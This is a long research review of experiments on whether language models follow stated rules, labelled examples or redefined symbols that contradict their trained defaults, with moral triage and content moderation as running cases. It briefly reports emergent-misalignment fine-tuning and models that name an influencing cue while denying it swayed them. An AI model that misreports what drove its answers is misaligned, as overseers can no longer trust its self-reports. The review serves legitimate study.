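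A theoretical result in the same work shows how training can create such strong defaults. When developers reward a model for some answers while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour, the best possible model gives each answer a probability of:

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(β × reward)

Here p₀ is the original probability and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If every answer on one side gets at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, training multiplies the odds of the first side by at least exp(βΔ). With β = 50 and Δ = 0.42, the median gap in one of the researchers' reward models, that factor is about 1.3 billion.

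Assuming that 5% of labels are wrong, Bayes' rule implies that only about seven more contrary examples would offset even that. A stronger prior alone is therefore unlikely to explain a default that survives dozens of them.

A strong default can form even when the people who rate answers disagree. When three-quarters of the simulated raters preferred one side, the model trained under the strongest pressure chose that side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous raters. With a 55% majority, the figure was still 70%. If most raters mildly prefer courteous messages, post-training could similarly turn that preference into a much firmer rule.

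### Cannot recognise or will not comply?

A model that fails to take the requested side may not recognize which answer supports that side, or it may recognize the answer and still give its usual one. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues changed only the task in the prompt, asking the model which of the two answers expressed a principle instead of asking it to follow that principle. They called a model unwilling if it identified the right answer but did not follow the principle, and unable if it failed both tasks.

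Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% of questions to 11% in Llama-3.1. On most questions where the model failed to follow a principle, it also failed to recognise the matching answer. It recognised the answer but did not give it in only a small share of cases.

The model may still have understood the other side despite this result. To pass, it had to identify the right answer for both principles, so random choices would succeed about 25% of the time. Its score of 11% is worse than random, which suggests that it kept picking the answer it had learned to favour, even when it only had to say which answer matched a description.

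The models' written answers support this reading. When the researchers removed the two options and asked for a written answer instead, a separate model rated how well the answer followed the principle, from 1 (arguing for the opposite side) to 7 (following it fully), with 4 as neutral. For the side that training opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The trained models could often still argue for a position that they would almost never select as an option. The trained habit seems to show most strongly when a model chooses between two labels, which is a risk for anyone who uses a model that way.

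Dierking and colleagues then took the final Llama-3.1 models and trained them only on recognition questions, covering both sides. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95% on new questions. The models also followed either principle slightly better in written answers than they had before this training. When the prompt stated no principle, they still chose the side from their original training 90% of the time.

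So a model can keep a strong default and still set it aside when asked. Some runs with direct preference optimisation, a different training method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, also suggest this. Under the weakest training pressure, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time by default but could still be steered on more than 80% of questions. That share fell below 25% under the strongest pressure.

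The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt are worded very similarly, so practice on one may have carried over directly to the other. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

A second experiment, on political survey questions, fits the explanation less well. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during one-sided training, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The low starting points make these figures hard to interpret, but the two abilities don't always rise and fall together. Recognition training still raised both to around 65%.

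All of this steering relied on a stated principle. The researchers never asked the models to infer one from labelled examples, as the site's operator wants. Examples could be harder to use, because the model has to find the rule before applying it, or easier, because each one shows an answer that fits the rule, much as the recognition training did. The operator could still borrow the test. Asking a model which of two posts adds no information, and then which one the site should remove, would help show whether it fails to recognize the distinction or fails to act on it.

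### The order of training

Two models that give the same answers may not be equally easy to redirect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on survey opinions, changing the mix of Democratic and Republican majority answers from one stage of training to the next. They then told the finished models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer, and counted how often they switched.

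Among Llama-3.1-8B models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, prompting switched 39% of answers if the first stage had been balanced, 14% if it had also leaned Democratic, and 2% if it had taught Republican answers. A clear preference in the first stage seems to have made later answers harder to shift with a prompt, even when the second stage reversed that preference.

Liu and colleagues used direct instructions and endorsements here rather than examples. They also trained on opinions alone, so the pattern may not hold for commercial models, whose training is much more varied. If it does, testing a model's defaults would not be enough to predict its resistance, and most operators have no access to the training history that would help.

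### What does safety training add?

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of safety training. Flan-PaLM's extra training consisted of ordinary tasks. The tuned models that Sorensen and colleagues tested had been through their developers' full post-training, and the researchers left comparing its stages to future work. Dierking and colleagues chose questions on which both answers were reasonable, so a model had no reason to refuse either. Arora and colleagues found a difference between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on unsafe behaviour, but the tuned version had received both instruction tuning and safety training, so the difference can't be attributed to safety training alone.

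To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would need to show the same contrary examples to two models that differ only in whether they received that training. A brief search of the literature up to late 2026 found no such experiment.

The nearest comparison involves fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares safety-trained versions of GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version. The helpful-only version's developers had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. The researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on incorrect answers in narrow subjects, which can make a model behave badly across many unrelated ones. Both became misaligned to a similar degree.

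Safety training therefore gave little protection against this sort of fine-tuning. It might still help a model resist examples in a prompt, which have to counteract everything the model has learned without changing its weights.

Safety training could add resistance by making a model less likely to approve of harmful conduct, or by making it object to any prompt that resembles a harmful one. The first effect should not interfere with a harmless rule, such as the ban on thank-you notes. The second might, because moderation prompts often contain insults and threats that the model only has to label. To find out which effect is present, researchers could test a helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart on both a harmless rule and a harmful one, counting refusals separately from wrong labels.

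## Do models follow examples that contradict moral and social convention?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no experiment that gave a model a few moral cases labelled by a rule that contradicts convention, then tested it on new cases. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which examples make a model more likely to choose unfairly, from training that reverses moral judgments, and from comparisons of moral judgments with other kinds of judgment.

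One small experiment used contrary norms, but it taught them through social interaction. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) describes 15 scenarios with rewritten norms, such as respecting children instead of seniors in all situations. Gemma4-E4B did better with a memory of earlier episodes than without one. Its score also rose by 0.20 points per episode, but with so few scenarios the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Respecting children also hardly violates convention, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models resist contrary norms.

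### Three examples of an unfair choice

The closest test of examples comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, by Blandfort and colleagues. They asked models which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had one to ten members. They tested five models, each with and without reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2.

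The researchers asked every question on its own, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was a set of three examples, presented as earlier exchanges in the conversation, in which the answer was always the same group, even though it was the smaller one. The other six cues were single sentences, such as a statement of the user's preference or a survey result.

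The examples conflict with the conventional standards that it is better to save more people and that wealth or handedness should not decide who lives. Models normally followed the first standard, picking the larger group 82% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with it.

Blandfort and colleagues measured the effect of a cue in percentage points and also in log odds, which they call steerability:

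s(d) = ln(odds of choosing group d with the cue) − ln(odds of choosing group d without it)

If s(d) is negative, the cue has backfired. Suppose a model saves the young 60% of the time with no cue, 80% with a cue favouring the young and 55% with a cue favouring the old. Its steerability is 0.98 towards the young but only 0.20 towards the old. Testing only one direction would miss this difference.

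The researchers ran the same test on BBQ, a set of questions used to check models for social stereotypes. Each question describes an ambiguous situation and asks, for instance, whether the grandmother or the grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The table gives the average size of each cue's effect on both tasks, and the share of statistically significant effects that were in the wrong direction.

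| Cue | Triage: shift (points) | Triage: steerability | Triage: backfires | BBQ: steerability | BBQ: backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 21 | 1.51 | 9.0% | 1.25 | 0% |
| Role-play as a group member | 19 | 1.52 | 5.0% | 0.26 | 27.8% |
| "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would…" | 16 | 1.08 | 31.4% | 1.24 | 14.3% |
| Emotional appeal | 16 | 1.11 | 8.1% | 1.23 | 20.7% |
| User's preference | 16 | 1.11 | 10.1% | 0.71 | 7.8% |
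| Survey result | 11 | 0.70 | 30.9% | 0.87 | 1.8% |
| Hearsay | 7 | 0.53 | 37.5% | 0.70 | 21.2% |

Three examples shifted triage choices by 21 percentage points on average, more than any other cue. A model that began by choosing both groups equally often and then always chose the group favoured in the examples would shift by 50 points, so the average shift was a little less than half of that.

The average may understate how much the examples affected the models, because the examples fit both "save right-handed people" and "save the smaller group". A model that inferred the rule about size would pick right-handed people only when they were the smaller group. Since the researchers balanced the group sizes, this would happen half the time, and the examples would seem to have had little effect. Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, contain this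 mistake. In some comparisons between men and women, models concluded that they should save the smaller group.

The same mistake might explain an odd result from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. With no cue, it chose to save rich people over poor people 15% of the time. Examples favouring the rich raised this to 48%, but examples favouring the poor also raised it, to 40%. If the model had inferred a rule about group size from both sets, we would expect both figures to be near 50%. But random answers would also produce figures near 50%, and Blandfort and colleagues did not test the group-size explanation.

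### Reasoning makes the examples more effective

Turning reasoning on increased the steerability of the examples by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. If the triage figure compares simple averages, steerability there rose from about 0.7 to 2.3. A model that started out choosing both groups equally often would then choose the favoured group 91% of the time instead of 67%.

Reasoning weakened cues that relied on social pressure, so it didn't make the models easier to influence in general. The effects of role-play, emotional appeals and the user's preference fell by an average of 65% on triage and by 5% to 26% on BBQ.

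In their traces, models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule, which may explain this result. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason right-handedness might matter more. DeepSeek concluded from examples about wealth that the task gave priority to the rich.

This is roughly the right inference under Bayes' rule when someone supplies labelled cases without explaining them. It is also encouraging for the operator of the site that removes thank-you notes, who wants the model to look for a rule. But a model can work out which answer the examples imply without changing how it would judge people elsewhere, and in some traces the models plainly treated the biased answers as a puzzle to solve.

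Traces also do not always show what produced an answer. In the triage task, the examples had large effects when a model wrote that it would follow them. When it did not mention them, the median effect was zero, though some individual choices still shifted strongly. In other cases, a model wrote that the examples were biased and copied them anyway.

Refusals complicate the results for Qwen3. With reasoning on, it gave invalid responses to 61.3% of questions when the examples favoured the rich, compared with 14.6% when they favoured the poor. The gap was similar for handedness, at 40.9% when the examples favoured right-handed people and 4.1% when they favoured left-handed people. Blandfort and colleagues attribute most invalid responses in their experiments to refusals, and excluded invalid responses when calculating how often a model chose each group. The examples were extremely effective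 on Qwen3's valid answers, but refusing to answer is also a form of resistance, which these scores don't measure.

### When a cue backfires

On triage, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, or 84 of 475 when calculated from the published percentages. Survey results, hearsay and appeals to what a good assistant would do accounted for 61 of the 84. The examples backfired in only 7 of 78 cases on triage and never on BBQ.

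Backfires also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 produced 35 of the 84, while DeepSeek produced only two. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects were backfires. Across all models, reasoning reduced the backfire rate from about 24% to 9%.

In many traces from triage backfires, the model appeals to fairness. When a cue favoured Americans, for example, a model might choose nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid national bias. Models also chose left-handed people to protect a minority. When the groups differed in wealth, models switched between saving more lives and giving priority to the poor, depending on which principle opposed the cue. A conventional value can therefore hold a model to its default and can also push it further from the answer that the prompt favours.

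Cues backfired in this way most often when they opposed an existing preference. Cues against a model's preferred group backfired in 26.1% of significant cases, compared with 13.1% for cues in favour of that group. An operator's rule that contradicts the model's default also opposes an existing preference.

Principled objection doesn't explain every backfire, though. The researchers asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that the cue had affected its choice. GPT-5.2 also reacted to content that gave it nothing to object to. Adding a wrong sum to the prompt lowered its preference for saving poor people by about 11 percentage points. Some backfires may come from an unstable preference that almost any added text can disturb.

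On BBQ, the researchers analysed 196 DeepSeek traces in which a single answer went against the cue. A principled objection was the main stated reason in only about 5% of them. The appeals to fairness may therefore be specific to questions about whose life to save.

Telling a model how past decisions were made can push it away from them. In a small pilot, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, without reasoning, which group of visa applicants to process first. It chose applicants linked to a Christian parish council over those linked to an Islamic cultural centre 89% of the time. This fell to 11% when the prompt stated that the office had usually given priority to the Christian group, and rose to 98% when it stated that the office had usually favoured the Muslim group. The model may have taken both statements as evidence of discrimination. The pilot did not test whether showing the same history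 as individual decisions would have a different effect.

### Moving away from a stereotype

Whether a model followed a cue also depended on which answer the cue indicated. The clearest case on BBQ came from questions linking income with an unflattering trait. The researchers had removed the "unknown" answer, so the models had to choose between a high-income and a low-income person even though the text supported neither.

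With no cue, the models chose the low-income person, the stereotyped answer, 68% of the time. Averaged across all seven kinds of cue, cues towards the high-income person lowered this by 19 points, to 49%, while cues towards the low-income person raised it by only 3 points, to 71%. But on unflattering questions about age, the two directions had nearly equal effects, at 12 and 11 points.

The cues against the stereotype brought the average to 49%, almost exactly an even split. In the terms used for flipped labels, they neutralised the default but did not override it. This could mean that the models more readily dropped a bias they had also learned to avoid than adopted the opposite bias. The average could also combine some models that reversed the stereotype with others that kept it.

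On triage, by contrast, models with a strong preference were usually easier to push further towards it than away from it. The correlation between a model's initial preference and the direction in which it was easier to push was +0.26 on triage, compared with −0.37 on BBQ. So we cannot predict how a default will respond to contrary pressure from its strength alone. Its subject also seems to matter, and another learned value may support the answer that contradicts a social stereotype.

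This complicates any prediction about the thank-you rule. "Thanking people is good" may be hard for a model to contradict because no other value opposes it. But the model has probably also learned that forums should stay on topic, which could help it follow the examples.

### Does a forced choice measure a value?

Blandfort and colleagues say that their method measures choices under pressure, not a model's values directly. The warning is reasonable because the models had to answer "A" or "B", although in practice they could have declined, asked for more information or explained that the groups deserve equal treatment. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 also dwelt on the word "preference" in the question and sometimes used it to treat a choice between lives as a harmless matter of taste.

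The models also sometimes suspected a test. DeepSeek considered whether a piece of hearsay had been included to see if the model could be swayed. A model that recognises an artificial puzzle may follow three strange examples more readily than it would in a hospital or on a moderation team. It may also follow them less readily if it concludes that the right response is to resist them.

A third set of questions, DailyDilemmas, is closer to ordinary life. One question is whether an injured footballer should play in an important match. Each answer expresses a value, such as courage or patience, without naming it. The three examples always favoured the same value, so the model had to work out what they had in common.

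Examples had much less effect here than on triage. Blandfort and colleagues report an average shift of 12.3 points across all seven cues and 15.4 points across the five single-sentence cues in the user's message. The other two cues, examples and role-play, must therefore have averaged less than 5 points. The same calculation for triage gives about 20 points.

Models readily detected that three answers favoured right-handed people, but three dilemmas resolved in favour of courage may not have conveyed the pattern. The experiment had no version with arbitrary labels, so we cannot tell whether the effect was small because the models missed the pattern or because they were unwilling to favour courage. This matters for the site's rule because "posts must add information" also names a quality that the model has to infer from varied cases.

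Sensitivity to a prompt is not always a fault in moral judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the details of dilemmas instead of adding examples. They spelled out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed also shifted, though family ties and suffering affected them more than consequences did.

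Models that strongly favoured keeping the rule shifted about as far as those that were less sure, so a firm default doesn't make a model insensitive to morally relevant facts. But flexibility about new facts could easily differ from flexibility about contrary labels, because a model can weigh a new fact by its existing standards but has to replace the standard to follow a contrary label.

### Pressure without evidence

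Another way to test moral defaults is to tell a model that other people disagree with it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a claim that experts or most respondents had chosen one answer. The claim gave no reason for that answer, so it tests deference rather than learning from examples.

They counted how often a claim corrected a wrong answer (the beneficial compliance rate, or BCR) and how often it spoiled a right one (the harmful compliance rate, or HCR). Their main measure is the ratio:

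A = BCR / HCR

A value above 1 means the model accepts good corrections more often than bad ones. The average was 1.58 on factual questions but 1.04 on moral ones. The researchers conclude that models follow moral pressure about equally often whether it improves or worsens the answer.

The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure should overturn its "right" and "wrong" answers equally often, so the ratio should be close to 1 whether or not the model can recognise good moral advice.

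Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same answer. The published counts show that answers to these questions still matched the labels only about 51% of the time. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6% on the moral questions, below the smallest Llama model, so the questions in this format may not have measured moral judgment well.

The experiment shows that many models abandon a moral answer without being given a reason. Models abandoned 37.1% of the moral answers that matched the benchmark, and 31.8% of the factual ones, after misleading claims. The moral figure ranged from 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini, so the rate varied more between models than between moral and factual questions.

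Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning raised the share of overturned moral answers to 50.7%, whereas on triage, reasoning had reduced the influence of social pressure. The experiments used different models and kinds of pressure, and most of the triage models had reasoning built in. Brief reasoning on request may give a model enough room to justify the suggested answer but not to question it.

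### Training models on reversed norms

If moral content made contrary labels unusually hard to learn, the difficulty might also appear when researchers change a model's weights. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) tested this in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* because a subgroup's norms can differ from the majority's. Their models were small by later standards, with 66 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

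The researchers began with Moral Stories, a dataset that pairs a norm with one action that follows it and another that breaks it. The model reads the norm and an action, then decides whether the action is moral. They also created a reversed version in which, for instance, "fat shaming is mean" became "it's good to fat shame", and swapped the labels to match.

Fine-tuning worked almost equally well on the original and reversed norms. Accuracy on new cases ranged from 78.0% to 94.2% for the original norms and from 77.0% to 93.0% for the reversed ones. For any one model, the two accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points. The moral defaults from pretraining evidently did not make the opposite labels much harder for these models to learn.

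The models apparently learned which actions to approve of and kept approving of them when the stated norm changed. Those trained on the original norms scored between 19% and 46% on the reversed ones, and those trained on the reversed norms did similarly badly on the originals. The best model trained on both versions together scored 90.8% on the original norms and 88.1% on the reversed ones. Pretraining helped, since copies of the same models without pretraining learned nothing useful from the mixed data.

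The experiment also distinguishes two ways of contradicting a norm. Kiehne and colleagues borrowed the distinction from deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. If OB(p) means that p is obligatory, then:

p is impermissible = OB(not p)

p is permissible = not OB(not p)

p is optional = not OB(p) and not OB(not p)

If something is not forbidden, it is permissible, but it may be either required or optional. The contrary of "you should not eat meat" could be "you should eat meat" or "it is okay to eat meat". Under the second, it is also okay to eat salad instead.

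Models trained only on the original norms or only on the reversed ones condemned roughly half the actions under optional norms, although every action was acceptable. Training on reversed norms did not teach models that a norm can also be optional. Models trained on original, reversed and optional norms recognised the optional ones almost perfectly.

The site's rule combines all these cases. It forbids thank-you notes, which convention encourages. It makes curt corrections optional, although convention mildly disapproves of them. It keeps the ban on insults. An experiment that reverses every moral judgment would therefore test a simpler change than the one the operator wants.

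These results come from fine-tuning on thousands of cases that each stated the norm, so they don't show that a few examples in a prompt would work. They suggest that if examples fail, the moral subject matter alone may not be the reason. More recent work still focuses on changing the model itself. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, provides a benchmark for editing a model's moral judgments under four ethical frameworks.

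### Do moral judgments use separate machinery?

Whether results from ordinary classification carry over to moral rules depends partly on whether a model uses the same components for moral judgments as for other ones. If it had separate components for morality, a test on etiquette or film reviews might be weak evidence of how it judges theft.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for such components in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by only a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed in a moral standard, others in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed.

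The researchers then copied the output of individual attention heads from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. They had already identified ten heads in each model that strongly influenced moral verdicts. They compared these heads' share of the total effect for moral pairs with their share for the other normative pairs.

The ratio was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the phrase ended with "is morally", and 0.90 without the word "morally". The heads that the researchers had selected for their effect on moral judgments therefore mattered at least as much for judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut as for judging moral cases. Removing them weakened the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, about equally for moral and other normative pairs.

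The overlap extends to some judgments that involve no norm. The same heads carried only about a fifth more of the effect for normative pairs than for descriptions of good or bad things. The difference disappeared when a phrase described something good or bad happening to a person and contained no cue such as "morally". This gives some support to using sentiment tasks as an analogy, since favourable reviews and approving moral judgments may share some of the same mechanisms.

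The models still distinguished morality from other standards. When asked to categorize a pair, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the internal signal for a pair's category weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all. The category contributes to a moral verdict, but most of the verdict does not seem to depend on it.

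For the thank-you rule, the overlap means an experiment on etiquette could tell us something about more serious norms, but it doesn't show that models would resist contrary examples equally in both cases. Liga and colleagues did not put contrary examples in the prompt. They also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text instead of their usual chat format, which may have reduced the influence of post-training. Two judgments can use the same attention heads and still differ in strength or in whether the subject triggers a refusal.

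### What a direct test would need

A direct test should first establish whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule when it has no reason to resist it. Recent results suggest that we can't assume it can. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed a model-controlled newcomer in simulated communities with arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. The newcomer could watch the others and see who received a public penalty. After 200 steps, the best model completed its task without breaking the norm in only 55.3% of test episodes. The models learned something from their own penalties but very little from other people's, and a moderation prompt consists entirely of decisions about other people.

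These norms had no familiar alternative, so a default cannot explain the failures. If a model did equally badly on the thank-you rule, we could not attribute this to a default toward politeness without a comparison. To help identify the cause, researchers could test the same posts with arbitrary labels, add a rule that convention neither supports nor opposes, such as requiring posts to mention a software version, and compare the results.

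| Why the model fails on the contrary rule | Contrary rule, "foo" and "bar" | Neutral rule, "violation" and "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| It won't condemn what convention approves | succeeds | succeeds |
| It can't find the distinction between the posts | fails | succeeds |
| It can't learn new rules from the examples | fails | fails |
| It won't use these label words in an unfamiliar way | succeeds | fails |

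Researchers can measure a model's resistance to the contrary rule by subtracting its accuracy with ordinary labels from its accuracy with arbitrary ones. If a model labels 90% of posts correctly with "foo" and "bar" but 60% with "violation" and "allowed", the gap is 30 points. The gap for the neutral rule shows how much of that difference would appear without moral conflict. The two rules should be about equally hard, which researchers can check by comparing the model's accuracy on each with arbitrary labels.

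The contrary rule should also contradict only part of convention, so that a model can't pass just by swapping the labels, which was one of the three readings of the operator's examples. A good rule would forbid some conduct that convention approves, make optional some that it discourages, and agree with convention on the rest. Researchers should report scores for these three groups separately, since a model might accept new permissions more readily than new prohibitions.

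The test cases also need to vary every incidental feature of the examples. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) taught models 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with an invented word, through conversations with a community that enforced them. When community members also had irrelevant habits, the models copied those too. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and explicit penalties did not stop them. If all the thank-you notes in a moderation prompt were short and ended with an exclamation mark, a model might learn to remove short posts that end with exclamation marks.

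To find out whether moral gravity affects resistance, researchers would need to test norms ranging from good manners to keeping promises to not stealing. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday norms, already includes people's ratings of conduct from "very bad" to "very good". Researchers could use these ratings to choose norms of different gravity, then match them for difficulty. If resistance rose steadily with gravity, that would suggest that graver judgments are stronger defaults, whereas a sudden rise in refusals at one point would suggest an effect of safety training. The ETHOS results on hate speech can't settle this, because they cover only one socially loaded category.

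The framing of the examples should stay the same throughout. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in some models, harmful answers in a prompt caused broader misbehaviour when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue than as evidence to consult. The triage experiment presented its examples as answers the model had already given, and a list of a moderator's past decisions might work differently.

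Three examples are also too few to show whether a default would persist in a longer prompt. A better experiment would record the model's probabilities after 0, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 examples, presented in several different orders. It would also teach the conventional version of each rule with the same number of examples, to reveal any difference between the two, and run every condition with and without reasoning. With 400 test posts per condition, the margin of error on each score would be about 5 points. This is affordable, since Blandfort and colleagues spent around $3,000 on their experiments, most of it on the runs with reasoning.

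## What happens when a stated rule contradicts what the model was trained on?

The operator of the question-and-answer site could also state the rule directly, telling the model to remove any post that adds no information, however polite it is. If the model still kept the thank-you notes, it could not be because it had failed to infer the rule from past decisions or had treated the labels as unreliable.

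In tests of this kind, the model is given a rule that differs from the familiar one and has to apply it. These tests isolate the influence of the default better than flipped labels do, but not perfectly, because a model may also fail if it misunderstands the new rule or if that rule is harder to apply than the old one. Most of the tests involve arithmetic, programming and word meanings, so they bear on moral rules only by analogy.

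### Early tests with altered conditions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven familiar tasks under altered conditions. The models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, worked in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judged chess openings in which the knights and bishops were swapped. The way to solve each task stayed the same, so a model with a general method should have done about equally well under the usual and the altered conditions.

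The models did consistently worse under the altered conditions, although they usually still beat chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to write code that drew objects upside down, its share of valid programs fell from 99% to 62%.

To check that the models understood each condition, the researchers also asked a much simpler question about it. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and a model that says 20 comes after 18 understands how the base works. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so its difficulty was mostly in applying the conditions.

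The models also did better under conditions that are common in ordinary text. Bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, were easier than bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. With up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 narrowed the gap with base 10 on addition problems, but the gap remained substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

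### Redefined symbols and model size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. Several of them state a rule that contradicts a familiar one.

In a task called Redefine, the prompt might say "Redefine π as 462" and ask for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. People who checked a sample of the 1,244 questions agreed with every intended answer. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models beat chance, but in more than half of the series, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the largest scored at or below it.

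Another task asked for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance, and lower than any GPT-3 model. In a third task, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and this trend was stronger in two series of models that developers had trained further on human ratings.

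McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining when the prompt contradicts it. This seems to conflict with the flipped-label results, in which larger models gave up their defaults more readily. One difference is that the flipped-label prompts contained many examples, while these results come from prompts that stated the redefinition once and gave no examples of its use. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that, on all the affected tasks, adding a single worked example stopped accuracy from falling steadily as models grew. Instead, accuracy either stayed flat across model sizes or fell at first and then recovered in the largest models.

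The small models' success may also be weak evidence that they can override a default. The prompt contains the number 462 but not the usual value of π, so a small model that has barely learned that value could answer "4" by copying from the prompt.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) later found the same trend in *Pitfalls of Scale*, where they assigned new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt wording and answer format affected the results but did not stop models from falling back on memorised values.

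### Formal rules with swapped symbols

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind. They wrote a complete set of formal rules for a small C-like programming language. They gave 11 models the rules, one worked example and a new program, and asked for the final values of the program's variables.

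The rules came in three versions. The first gave every symbol its usual meaning. In the second, symbols swapped meanings, so "+" meant subtract, "*" meant divide and "<" meant greater than. The third replaced the symbols with characters it defined from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training text.

The second version, with swapped symbols, corresponds to flipped labels, and the third, with new symbols, corresponds to arbitrary labels. Subtracting a model's score on the second from its score on the third gives a rough measure of how strongly the default influences its answers.

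The table shows results on short programs, typically about 19 lines long, that the researchers had adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek variant of Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |
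| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 29% | 4% | 12% |

The pull is 43 points for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose by more than 40 points both with the usual meanings and with the new symbols, but it did not improve at all when the meanings of familiar symbols were swapped. Written reasoning evidently helped the model keep track of the program, but it did not help the model use "+" to subtract.

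The scoring is strict because one mistake can make the final result wrong. A model that applies an altered rule correctly 98% of the time would get a program with 20 such steps right only about 67% of the time. GPT-5 mini may therefore follow the altered rules nearly always, even though it scored 79%. A score of 2% is too low for occasional mistakes to explain, and is roughly what we would expect from a model that runs every program by the usual meanings.

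Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain the low scores. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked the models to match formal rules with plain-English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most models got almost all of these right, including the ones about swapped symbols, so they could identify an altered rule and still fail to apply it. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment on stated cultural principles, by contrast, models that could not follow a principle usually could not recognise the matching answer either.

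Some models' scores depended heavily on the notation used for the rules. With swapped symbols, QwQ 32B's score fell from 71% in K, the notation used in the table, to 7% in a second notation that breaks each calculation into smaller steps, while o3-mini's score rose from 41% to 63%. With new symbols, QwQ 32B did slightly better in the second notation than in K. The models' knowledge of "+" was the same in both notations, so a score on one version of a rule is not a fixed measure of how strong a default is.

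On longer programs, the default affected even the best model. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, again with the K notation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped ones. The 23-point gap between new and swapped symbols had not appeared on short programs. Testing a model on a few easy cases may therefore overstate how reliably it will follow an unfamiliar rule on harder ones.

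### Instructions that go against training habits

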